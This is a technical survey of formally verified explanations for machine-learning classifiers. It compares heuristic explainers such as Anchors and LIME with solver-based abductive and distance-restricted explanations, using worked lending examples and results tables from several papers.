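Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, applied this approach to boosted trees, which add up the scores from many small decision trees and predict the class with the highest total. Each path through a tree becomes a constraint, such as "if the animal has feathers, this tree contributes 0.2853", and further constraints define the totals. Numerical features can be handled too, because the trees only compare them with a finite number of cut-offs, and all values between two neighbouring cut-offs have the same effect on the prediction.

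Their smallest example sorts animals into seven classes, with one tree per class and one question per tree.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
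| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and isn't venomous. "Amphibian" scores 0.0079 and "reptile" scores −0.0445. The model never uses two of the features in the rule, hair and teeth.

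The solver's explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Venom isn't among them. Under these conditions, "reptile" scores −0.0445 even without venom, and every other class scores below −0.053. For a bear, the single condition "gives milk" is enough, because no other tree can produce a score as high as 0.3615.

### Anchors and LIME on five datasets

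Ignatiev and colleagues then tested full-sized models. For each of five datasets, they trained boosted trees on 80% of the data, with 50 trees per class, each at most three questions deep. They ran Anchors and LIME on every distinct instance and passed the results to a solver.

An explanation is optimistic if its features don't guarantee the prediction, so the solver finds a counterexample. A pessimistic explanation does guarantee the prediction but contains at least one unnecessary feature. An explanation with neither fault is realistic. The adult (income), lending and recidivism (rearrest) datasets come from the original Anchors experiments. The compas dataset covers criminal reoffending, and german covers credit risk. The last two columns give the average number of features in an anchor before and after the solver repaired or shortened it.

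| Dataset | Instances | Optimistic, Anchors | Optimistic, LIME | Features, Anchors | Features, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lengths of the rules largely explain the failures. On the german data, a rule needed nine of the 21 features on average to guarantee the prediction, but the anchors used only about two. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, so a short rule can guarantee it.

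LIME did better than Anchors on four datasets, but the comparison favours LIME. The user has to set how many features LIME reports, and Ignatiev and colleagues used the size of an abductive explanation that the solver had already found. This usually gave LIME more features than Anchors selected. LIME's features also aren't presented as sufficient. Its explanations were pessimistic more often too, in up to 20.6% of cases compared with at most 1.7% for Anchors.

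On four of the datasets, the solver took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average to test an explanation, and on the german data 1.33 seconds. To repair an optimistic explanation, the solver starts from all the features and tries to drop those outside the anchor first, so that the result stays close to the original. The repair took under half a second on four datasets and about eight seconds on the german data, where finding the smallest possible explanation took about a minute.

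Marques-Silva later cited such results as evidence that most feature sets from methods like Anchors are not sufficient for the prediction, and so can mislead people by leaving out critical features.

### Counting the exceptions

An anchor is guaranteed only to have high precision under its own perturbation distribution, but a single exception anywhere makes it optimistic. These failure rates therefore don't show that Anchors missed its guarantee. Every anchor on the german data could have met it, even though 99.7% of them failed this test.

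A fairer test measures how common the exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this with a model counter, a program that estimates how many solutions a set of constraints has. ("Model" here is a logician's word for a solution.) They calculated

(inputs that satisfy the rule and get the instance's prediction) / (inputs that satisfy the rule)

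which is the rule's precision when every combination of feature values is equally likely.

They used binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because these translate easily into yes/no constraints. The networks were small, with about 25 neurons per layer, but the one for the adult data still became a formula with 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. They computed anchors for 300 random inputs from each dataset, with a threshold of 0.95. The average reported precision was about 0.99 on all three datasets. The table shows how far, on average, the counted precision fell below the reported precision. For the last column, they counted only inputs that differ from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule.

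| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

On the adult data, the average anchor held for only about 65% of the combinations it covered, and for about 79% of those near the instance. So the exceptions are often numerous, and many are fairly close to the instance.

The counts are approximate, and each is formally guaranteed only to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with 80% probability. Narodytska and colleagues relied on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%. An error of that size couldn't produce a gap of 0.34.

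Random error in Anchors is an unlikely cause too, because the method draws enough samples to estimate a precision near 0.99 with an error much smaller than this gap. The two figures probably differ because they refer to different distributions. Anchors fills in the features outside the rule from real rows of data, while the counter gives every combination equal weight. As in the lending example, one rule can have quite different precisions under two distributions, and both figures can be correct.

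A model counter isn't necessary for the test over all inputs. Narodytska and colleagues note that random sampling can measure this precision very efficiently. The counter becomes useful when further constraints, such as closeness to the instance, make suitable inputs hard to find at random.

### Leaving out combinations that never occur

Many of the combinations of feature values that a solver or counter considers could not describe a real person. Without constraints to exclude these combinations, a solver may refute a rule with a husband who has never married. A defender of Anchors can reasonably say that such exceptions don't matter. That reply doesn't apply to the toad, which is a real animal from the dataset, but it might apply to most counterexamples.

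Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested the reply in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They searched each training set for short if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They added these rules to the solver's constraints, so that a counterexample had to obey all of them. They used 24 datasets in 62 versions, which differ in how finely they divide numerical features. The models were boosted trees, binarised networks and decision lists, which predict using the first rule that applies in an ordered list of if-then rules. The table gives the average percentage of correct explanations, first with all combinations allowed and then with the impossible ones excluded.

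| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |

About two-thirds of the anchors that had failed now passed, because every counterexample to them broke at least one of the rules. The reply is therefore largely right, and the evidence notably comes from a team that includes all three researchers behind the 2019 test on boosted trees. More than a quarter of anchors still had an exception that no rule excluded, but Anchors permits exceptions, so these may still have met their guarantee. Checking this would require counting the exceptions among realistic inputs only. The formula of Narodytska and colleagues can include such constraints, but in their experiments they counted either all combinations or those near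 the instance.

SHAP scored highly on this check partly because its explanations were long. Yu and colleagues turned SHAP's and LIME's feature scores into sets of features by keeping every feature whose score favoured the prediction. Larger sets pass the check more easily, and most of the correct sets contained many unnecessary features.

The extra rules also make abductive explanations shorter, because an explanation that contains "husband" no longer needs "married". For boosted trees on the adult data, the smallest explanation had 5.0 features on average without the rules and 2.8 with them. On the recidivism data the average fell from 6.0 to 4.0.

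A combination that is absent from the training data may still be possible. The search found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average, and new cases broke the average rule a little under 1% of the time. If both averages applied to the same dataset, a new case would break nearly 20 rules on average, although a few very unusual cases could account for most of that. A solver that assumes the rules therefore excludes some real people, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Yu and colleagues also give a procedure that lists the rules a particular explanation depends on, so a user who knows that one of these rules is false can reject the explanation.

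### How constraints can hide what the model uses

Excluding impossible inputs can also produce an explanation that mentions the wrong feature, as *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) describes. Suppose a model looks only at whether a person is pregnant, and a constraint states that only women can be. For a man, "is not pregnant" is an abductive explanation, but so is "is a man", because every man the constraint allows gets the same prediction. A reader who sees only the second explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses sex. Realistic samples cause the same problem for Anchors, as when the rule "income ≥ 50" left out the debts that the lender's model uses.

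There can be very many such explanations. In another of their examples, the model uses only the last of n yes/no features, and a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, a "yes" for any ten of the other twenty guarantees the prediction, so there are 184,756 explanations that don't mention the only feature the model uses.

Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping an explanation only if no other valid explanation covers all the same people and more. "Is not pregnant" covers all men and most women, so it replaces "is a man". In the example with 21 features, only the explanation with the last feature remains. Comparing coverage doesn't always identify the feature the model uses, because if two features always occur together, explanations based on either one cover the same people. It also makes the solver's task considerably harder in the worst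 case.

### Checking only a sample

A solver needs the full details of the model, which its owner may want to keep secret, and many models are too large to check this way. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define sample-based abductive explanations, which need only a sample of inputs and their predictions. Such an explanation is a minimal set of features such that every input in the sample that shares the instance's values on those features receives the same prediction as the instance. The sample can be the training data or a batch of queries to a black box.

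*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives a faster way to find an explanation. For each input in the sample whose prediction differs from the instance's, the method lists the features on which the input differs from the instance. The explanation must contain at least one feature from each list, because otherwise it would also cover the corresponding input.

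Their example has four yes/no features, all switched on in the instance. The sample contains seven of the sixteen possible inputs, and four of these have a different prediction from the instance. The lists of features on which these four differ from the instance are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. Feature 1 is in every list, so it is an explanation by itself. Features 2 and 4 together are another. The algorithm starts with all the features and drops each one in turn, unless that would leave some list with no feature in the explanation. It keeps a running count for each list, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of features times the sample size. The method that Cooper and Amgoud outlined takes longer, by another factor of the number of features.

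The guarantee covers every input in the sample but does not extend beyond it. When Marques-Silva and colleagues add the other nine inputs, features 2 and 4 still guarantee the prediction, but feature 1 no longer does. They call sample-based explanations optimistic because a larger sample can show that an explanation is missing features, but never that one of its features is unnecessary.

If the sample is random, it can support a weaker claim about new inputs. To certify a precision of 0.95 with twenty features, the calculation given for Anchors requires the chosen explanation to cover about 330 other inputs from the sample, all with the right prediction. Many explanations will cover far fewer. For example, if incomes are recorded exactly and nobody else in the sample earns 70,312, "income is 70,312" is a valid sample-based explanation that covers only one person. Sorting incomes into ranges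 first makes such narrow explanations less likely.

Explanations for different predictions can also contradict each other. A model that separates mammals from other animals might classify a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and an eagle as a non-mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations hold in a sample without a platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young on milk. Sample-based explanations can therefore conflict, and so can anchors. Cooper and Amgoud show that explanations checked against every possible input can't, because an input that fit both explanations would need two different predictions.

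Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the speed of their algorithms on 30 datasets with 1,000 to more than a million rows and 10 to 250 features. Finding one explanation took at most 71 seconds. Before that, they removed every list that contained another, which took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. Somebody who wants only one explanation can skip this step, because the algorithm also works on the full set of lists. The researchers explained the classes recorded in the datasets instead of a model's predictions, and didn't test how often the explanations hold for new inputs.

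### Confident and barely decided predictions

Even an explanation that holds for every possible input guarantees only the predicted class, not the confidence that many models also report. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows that one abductive explanation can cover both confident and barely decided predictions. In one case from the adult data, a boosted-tree model was 98% confident in its prediction. The abductive explanation had five features, but some inputs with the same five values would receive that prediction with only 51% confidence.

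They define an explanation's minimum confidence threshold as the model's score for the least confident prediction that the explanation covers. With two classes, boosted trees produce a score s. The model predicts the positive class if s is at least 0, and its confidence in that class is

1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 means 50% confidence and a score of 3 means about 95%. For a positive prediction, the solver finds the lowest score among all inputs that match the instance on the explanation's features.

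The same calculation can produce explanations with a stronger guarantee. The user chooses a minimum score τ, and the procedure drops a feature only if the lowest possible score stays at or above τ. Setting τ to 0 gives an ordinary abductive explanation. The minimum can't exceed the instance's own score, because every explanation covers the instance. In the adult example, a different explanation with six features raised the guaranteed confidence from 51% to 89%.

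Chagas and colleagues explained 100 predictions of each class on four datasets, setting τ to 25%, 50% or 75% of the instance's score. Each pair in the table gives the average guaranteed confidence and the average number of features for the positive class.

| Dataset (features) | Confidence in the instance | Ordinary explanation | τ at 25% | τ at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, telescope data (10) | 0.84 | 0.59, 3.5 | 0.70, 4.0 | 0.81, 5.3 |
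| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58, 4.9 | 0.71, 5.1 | 0.84, 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62, 3.3 | 0.91, 4.7 | 0.99, 8.0 |
| Spambase, email (57) | 0.92 | 0.52, 13.3 | 0.71, 15.2 | 0.89, 19.1 |

Ordinary explanations guaranteed little more than a bare majority, even though the model was confident about the instances themselves. This is because the solver builds them by dropping every feature it can until the prediction is about to change.

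At the highest threshold, the explanation becomes 44% longer on Spambase and more than doubles in length on the mushroom data. Chagas and colleagues describe the extra length as modest, but they measure it against the number of features in the dataset, and on Spambase it is about 10% of the 57 features. The lowest threshold offers a better trade-off. On the adult data, it raises the guaranteed confidence by 13 points and adds only 0.2 features on average. For between 1% and 34% of instances, depending on the dataset and class, the search found an explanation of the same size with a higher minimum confidence.

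The confidence here is the model's own, and a model can give a wrong prediction with high confidence. So a guaranteed confidence of 0.89 doesn't mean the prediction is correct for 89% of the people the explanation covers.

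## Guarantees limited to a fixed distance from the input

An ordinary abductive explanation has to hold however far the free features move. For the applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20, the solver has to check even an income of zero. This guarantee is stronger than necessary for someone who only wants to know what keeps the decision stable near the applicant's figures, and it is slow to prove for a neural network. Earlier solver-based methods could explain only networks with a few tens of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

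Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, therefore limited the guarantee to a fixed distance. Let x be the instance, f the model and ε a radius that the user chooses. A set S of features is sufficient within ε if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S and satisfies ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

A distance-restricted explanation is a minimal set of this kind. The user also chooses how to measure the distance ‖z − x‖. A common choice is the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single feature. Under this norm, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others.

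An adversarial example is an input within ε of the original that receives a different prediction. A distance-restricted explanation is therefore a minimal set of features that, when fixed, leaves no adversarial example within ε. Researchers had already built robustness verifiers, which either find an adversarial example within a given distance or prove that none exists. Any such verifier can compute these explanations if it lets the user fix some of the features.

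### Freeing one feature at a time

The algorithm is the same one-pass deletion that finds ordinary abductive explanations, except that a robustness verifier searches for the counterexample, and only within distance ε of the input. It frees each feature in turn and fixes it again only if the verifier then finds an adversarial example.

Suppose each of the applicant's figures can move by up to 15. The algorithm first frees income, which can then fall to 55. With debt still at 20, the difference is 35, above the required 30, so no adversarial example exists and income stays free. Next the algorithm frees debt too. An income of 55 and a debt of 35 differ by only 20, so the lender refuses and the algorithm fixes debt again. The explanation is "debt is 20", which guarantees approval for any income from 55 to 85. If the algorithm had started with debt, it would have returned "income is 70".

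If the verifier runs out of time while checking a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva fix that feature again, just as they would if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The final set still guarantees the prediction, but it may contain unnecessary features.

### How the radius changes the explanation

The applicant's income exceeds the debt by 50, which is 20 more than approval requires. If both figures can vary by up to ε, the difference can shrink by as much as 2ε, so the approval is safe for ε up to 10. If only one can vary, the difference can shrink by at most ε, so the approval is safe for ε up to 20.

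| Radius ε | Minimal sets to fix | Minimal sets whose change can alter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | The empty set | None |
| Above 10, up to 20 | {income} or {debt} | {income, debt} |
| Above 20 | {income, debt} | {income} or {debt} |

The last column lists contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change, within ε, can alter the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that each column determines the other. Fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive explanation could change together. When ε is above 20, changing either income or debt alone can reverse the decision, so the explanation has to fix both. When ε is between 10 and 20, only changing both can reverse it, so fixing either one is enough.

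Huang and Marques-Silva also state that the number of explanations never falls as ε grows, but in the lending example it drops from two to one when ε passes 20. The size of the smallest explanation, however, can't fall as ε grows, because any set that works at a large radius also works at a smaller one.

When no adversarial example exists within distance ε of the input, the only explanation is the empty set, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) point out in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. The reader then learns that the decision is stable within that distance, but not which features it depends on.

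The same paper speeds up the search for contrastive explanations. The method lists the features and uses binary search to find the shortest stretch from the start of the list that allows an adversarial example when its features are free to vary. The last feature in that stretch must belong to the explanation, so the method keeps it, discards everything after it and searches the features before it in the same way. For an image of 784 pixels, each search takes about ten calls to the verifier, so finding a five-pixel explanation takes roughly 60 calls instead of 784.

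### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

Huang and Marques-Silva tested their algorithm on 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs, more than ten times as many as earlier methods could handle, but only five input features. They used the Marabou verifier to explain three random inputs per network, at radii of 0.05 and 0.1. Explanations at the larger radius took longer because the verifier had more space to search.

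Images are harder because the algorithm needs a call for every pixel. Freeing several pixels in one step would save time, but features that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. At a radius of 15, for example, the lender's analyst can free income or debt, but not both.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, solve this by adding up the harm that each freed feature could do. For each rival class i, they compute a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the score of the predicted class. Let bᵢ be the value of this bound at the instance, and cᵢⱼ the most that freeing feature j can add to it. Freeing a whole set A is safe if, for every rival class i,

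bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, where the sum runs over the features j in A

For the lender, b is −20, and at a radius of 15 each feature can add 15, so one feature fits within the limit but two exceed it. Finding the largest safe set is a knapsack problem, like packing as many items as possible into a bag of limited capacity. FAME chooses features greedily, each time adding the one that uses the smallest share of the capacity.

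The bound can be much higher than the true worst case, especially in deep networks, so FAME may fail to free irrelevant features. It therefore works in rounds. In each round, it computes a tighter bound by assuming that only a limited number of the remaining features change at once, and it frees no more features than that limit. Finally, it tests the leftover features individually.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a leading earlier method that uses binary search and Marabou. They used small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST, radius 0.05) and traffic signs (GTSRB, radius 0.01). The averages cover only images with an adversarial example within the radius, since the others have empty explanations. Each cell gives the number of fixed features and the time in seconds on a laptop-class processor.

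| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Its explanations were smaller on three and slightly larger on the fully connected sign network, so the paper's claim that they are consistently smaller is a little too strong. FAME on its own can produce smaller explanations than VERIX+, even though only VERIX+ guarantees a minimal set, because a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest.

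The paper also tests a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which sorts small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels into ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, a barely visible change, VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only about five pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports a lower average of 241 for the complete method, probably over a different set of images, because the extra steps can only free more pixels. Either way, the explanation fixes more than half of the picture, even though each pixel can change only slightly. The guarantee is valid, but it tells a person little about which parts of the picture the network used.

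### Models built to be easier to explain

Another approach is to choose a model whose structure makes the proof easier. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds the outputs. The worst case for several free features is then the sum of their separate worst cases. The lender's model is also additive, so the two losses of ε added up to 2ε.

Purely additive models can't represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only at a certain age. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models that also contain small networks for pairs or larger groups of features. They proved that finding the smallest explanation can then be as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even if each group contains only a few features. In the worst case, finding it takes exponentially many calls to a verifier.

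The difficulty comes from features that appear in several groups. Suppose feature 2 is free and can be 0 or 1. One group contributes −2 when it is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so the prediction is safe. But adding each group's worst case gives −4, which is impossible because feature 2 can't be both 0 and 1.

Refaeli and colleagues offer two ways around this. The first accepts the pessimistic total and requires it to stay on the right side of the decision boundary. This stricter condition still guarantees the prediction, but the explanation may fix more features than necessary. The second restricts the model so that overlapping groups merge into a few small blocks that share no features. The worst cases of all the blocks can then occur together, and the method finds the smallest explanation of the model itself.

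They tested models with pairwise interactions on nine tabular datasets, with a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm. For six of these datasets, the table compares the restricted models' smallest explanations with the explanations from the one-pass deletion algorithm, which used the same verifier.

| Dataset (features) | Features fixed, smallest | Features fixed, deletion | Seconds, smallest | Seconds, deletion |
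|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (20) | 31.3% | 66.3% | 216 | 3,064 |
| HELOC, home-equity credit (22) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 | 2,991 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (13) | 19.7% | 31.5% | 40 | 1,334 |
| Adult, income (14) | 19.5% | 25.7% | 867 | 1,070 |
| Heart disease (13) | 18.9% | 24.5% | 183 | 921 |
| California housing (8) | 15.7% | 16.9% | 50 | 10 |

On the credit datasets, the deletion algorithm fixed more than twice as many features as necessary. With any method that guarantees only a minimal set, the reader can't tell how much shorter the explanation could have been.

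Some of the averages are low because many explanations are empty. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the smallest explanation fixed an average of 1.6% of the features. That is about half a feature per patient, so more than half of the patients must have had an empty explanation.

The clearest test of the radius used the heart-disease data and the stricter condition. Refaeli and colleagues first generated explanations for 61 patients at a radius of 0.1, then let the continuous measurements range over all the values in the training data.

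| Allowed changes | Features fixed | Seconds | Patients solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of 0.1 | 29.1% | 130.5 | 61 of 61 |
| Whole admissible space | 61.2% | 303.0 | 60 of 61 |

The explanation grew from about four features to eight. The stricter condition probably accounts for some of this growth, since the figure for the deletion algorithm, which doesn't use it, rose from 27.1% to 53.5%. But the deletion algorithm took about 46 minutes per patient and finished for only 48 and 51 of the 61 patients.

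For one patient whom the model judged free of heart disease, the method fixed five features: chest-pain type, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of part of the ECG, and thalassaemia status. A version of the deletion algorithm that tries the least influential features first returned eight features, including four of these five. Refaeli and colleagues write that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method shows this only for the stricter condition. All five features are categories coded as whole numbers, so if the radius of 0.1 applied to them, they could not change at all and none would need fixing. The radius probably applied only to continuous measurements such as age.

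Interactions didn't always improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. On the heart-disease data, a purely additive model was as accurate as one with interactions, at 85%, and took about one second to explain. On COMPAS and the housing data, interactions raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Larger groups soon became impractical. On the bicycle-hire data, models with groups of four features were 1.3 points more accurate than those with pairs, but the method explained only 32% of the cases within its one-hour limit.

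### The choice of radius and norm

Since the explanation depends so heavily on ε, a user needs a reason for choosing one value over another, but the experiments offer little guidance. Boumazouza and colleagues took their radii for digits and traffic signs from the VERIX+ experiments to compare the methods directly. Refaeli and colleagues used 0.1 for all nine datasets. They had standardised the continuous features, so this is a tenth of a standard deviation, whether the feature is a person's age or the size of a debt. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest basing ε on how many inputs the explanation is meant to cover, or on how much robustness the user wants, but neither suggestion gives a specific value.

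The explanation also depends on the norm used to measure distance. With the maximum norm, the explanation for the lender's applicant needs no fixed features up to a radius of 10. The limit is about 14 with Euclidean distance and 20 with the sum of the two changes. At a radius of 12, the maximum norm therefore gives a one-feature explanation and the other two give an empty one.

Rescaling can change which feature appears in the explanation. Suppose the analyst divides income by 100 and debt by 50, so that both run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.3, income can then fall by 30, but debt can rise by only 15. Fixing income is therefore enough to guarantee approval, but fixing debt is not. With the same model and applicant, the two features were interchangeable at every radius in the original units, so the difference comes entirely from the scaling.

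A radius can be meaningful if it comes from something outside the model, such as the known error of a blood test. But a distance-restricted explanation still assumes that the fixed features have exactly their recorded values, even though measurement error would affect those values too.

### What a local robustness check establishes

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a more basic criticism of robustness checks. Along a straight line between any two inputs with different predictions, the prediction has to change somewhere, and at that point an arbitrarily small step can change it. So every classifier with continuous features that doesn't always give the same answer has inputs where it isn't robust, however small ε is.

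Their example has one feature and five training points, at 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The trained model switches class at about 0.6946. A check at the five training points finds no adversarial example for any radius below 0.0054, the distance from the boundary to the point at 0.7. An input right at the boundary can still change class within such a radius, so passing the check does not show that the model is robust for all inputs.

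They also searched for such inputs in 13 binarised networks trained on digits or small photographs. For every network, a solver found two inputs that received different predictions but differed in only one feature, which could change by any amount. The search took between 0.2 and 158 seconds. In a second search, every feature could change at once, but only by the smallest step that the networks register, and this also succeeded for all 13 networks.

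The argument refutes any claim that a model is robust everywhere, and it shows that passing a check at a sample of points doesn't support such a claim. Izza and Marques-Silva go further and call current efforts to deliver even local robustness misguided, which doesn't follow. A correct proof that the prediction stays constant within ε of one input still holds for that input. Every decision rule with a cut-off, even a good one, has cases next to the cut-off. The useful question is how many real cases are close enough for the decision to change. In the lending example, if each figure can move by 1, only about 4% of applicants are.

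A distance-restricted explanation is a claim about one instance, so this criticism doesn't refute it. Izza and Marques-Silva themselves defend robustness verifiers as tools for computing explanations. But the explanation has the same limits as the robustness check used to compute it. "Debt is 20" guarantees approval for the applicant with an income of 70 if income moves by at most 15. The guarantee doesn't cover somebody with a debt of 20 and an income of 45, whom the lender would refuse.

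### The case for accepting the limit

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, presents the radius as a deliberate trade-off in which the explanation is no longer guaranteed to hold over the whole input space, but existing tools can compute it. Computing it is about as hard as checking robustness once for each feature, so explanations become faster to compute as verifiers improve.

This is a good reason to use some radius for networks like ResNet-2B, where exact methods fail even at a radius of 2/255. The reason is weaker for small models with a helpful structure. Refaeli and colleagues could explain the predictions for almost every heart patient in about five minutes each, with no limit on the continuous measurements. This reason also doesn't justify choosing a radius of 0.1 over 0.2.

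Finding the radii at which the explanation changes makes the result depend less on a single choice of radius. Izza and Marques-Silva raise this problem in their 2023 paper. For the lender's applicant, these radii are 10 and 20, and both are easier to interpret than an explanation at one arbitrary radius. The applicant could see that the approval holds for any error of up to 10 in both figures, and for an error of up to 20 in either one if the other is exact. For a neural network, finding these radii requires running the algorithm repeatedly, and the runs usually take longer as the radius grows.

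## Explaining a prediction when the input is known only to lie in a region

The guarantees described so far start from the recorded input. But if the lender's form rounds amounts to the nearest ten, a recorded income of 70 could be between 65 and 75, and a recorded debt of 20 between 15 and 25. The applicant may then ask whether the exact figures would change the approval or the reason given for it.

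### When a guarantee covers the true input

Let x be the recorded input, U the uncertainty region and R the explanation region. The true input is an unknown point in U. A worst-case guarantee covers it, whichever point it is, if

U ⊆ R, and f(z) = f(x) for every z in U

The first condition means that the explanation applies to the applicant whatever the true figures are, and the second that the prediction is also the same for all of them. If the explanation has no exceptions, the second condition follows from the first. Anchors allow exceptions, and some may lie inside U, so anyone relying on an anchor has to check both conditions.

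The second condition holds with the rounded figures. Even the least favourable combination, an income of 65 and a debt of 25, gives a difference of 40, which is above the required 30. Whether the first condition holds depends on the rule.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Applies to every possible true input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| income ≥ 70 | 0.967 | 0.30 | No |
| income ≥ 65 | 0.936 | 0.35 | Yes |
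| income ≥ 65 and debt ≤ 35 | 1.00 | 0.245 | Yes |

The rule "Income ≥ 70" passes the usual precision threshold of 0.95, but the recorded income lies exactly on its boundary. The true income is below 70 in half of the uncertainty region, where the lender would still approve the applicant but the rule wouldn't explain the approval.

The rule "Income ≥ 65" applies throughout the region, and the lender approves every applicant in the region. Anchors would still reject this rule because its precision over all applicants is below 0.95. The exceptions are all applicants with debts above 35, and this applicant's debt can't be that high. The third rule covers the region and has no exceptions anywhere.

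Suppose instead that the applicant only estimated the income, which could be wrong by 20, while the debt could still be wrong by 5. The true income is then between 50 and 90, and the prediction varies across the possible inputs. For example, the lender would refuse an income of 52 with a debt of 24. No rule can fix this, because the second condition fails.

The refusals occupy one corner of the region, where income is below 55 and debt is above 20. If all errors are equally likely, the chance of a refusal is about 3%, so a 95% guarantee holds but a worst-case guarantee does not. The 95% guarantee depends on the assumption that all errors are equally likely. If applicants only ever overstate their income, the true figure is between 50 and 70, the chance of a refusal doubles to about 6%, and the 95% guarantee fails as well.

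### Why high precision does not carry over

Because precision is an average over the rule's whole region, the exceptions could be concentrated among the applicant's possible true values.

A simple bound shows how much precision can guarantee. Let p be the probability density of the samples that satisfy the rule, and q the density of the applicant's possible true values. If q is never more than M times p, then

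Pr[ different prediction, for z drawn from q ] ≤ M × (1 − precision)

because an exception can count at most M times as heavily under q as under p.

"Income ≥ 65" covers an area of 35 × 50 = 1,750 in the plane of income and debt, and the uncertainty region has an area of 10 × 10 = 100. With uniform samples and uniform errors, M is 17.5. The bound is then 0.064 × 17.5, or about 1.12, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The refusals under this rule take up an area of 112.5, which is larger than the whole uncertainty region, so someone who knew only the precision couldn't rule out that the lender would refuse every possible version of this applicant.

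The rule would need a precision of 0.997 to bring the bound down to 5%. Certifying that precision takes about 1,050 matching samples in a row, compared with 59 for a precision of 0.95. More features make the problem much worse. If the error in each feature spans a fifth of the range that the rule allows, M is 25 for two features, 3,125 for five and nearly 10 million for ten.

Sampling the uncertainty region directly takes far less computation. If 59 random draws from the error distribution all receive the same prediction as the recorded input, then with 95% confidence at least 95% of the possible true inputs receive it too. This holds for any number of features. The result applies to only one applicant, so the analyst needs new draws for the next one.

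A solver with access to the model's inner workings can check the whole region. For a neural network, a robustness verifier can do this once the analyst divides each feature by the size of its error. The uncertainty region then consists of all inputs within a distance of 1 in the maximum norm.

The verifier may also fail to reach an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore separates the features that the verifier couldn't decide from those that can change the prediction. An undecided check of the uncertainty region should likewise be treated as giving no guarantee.

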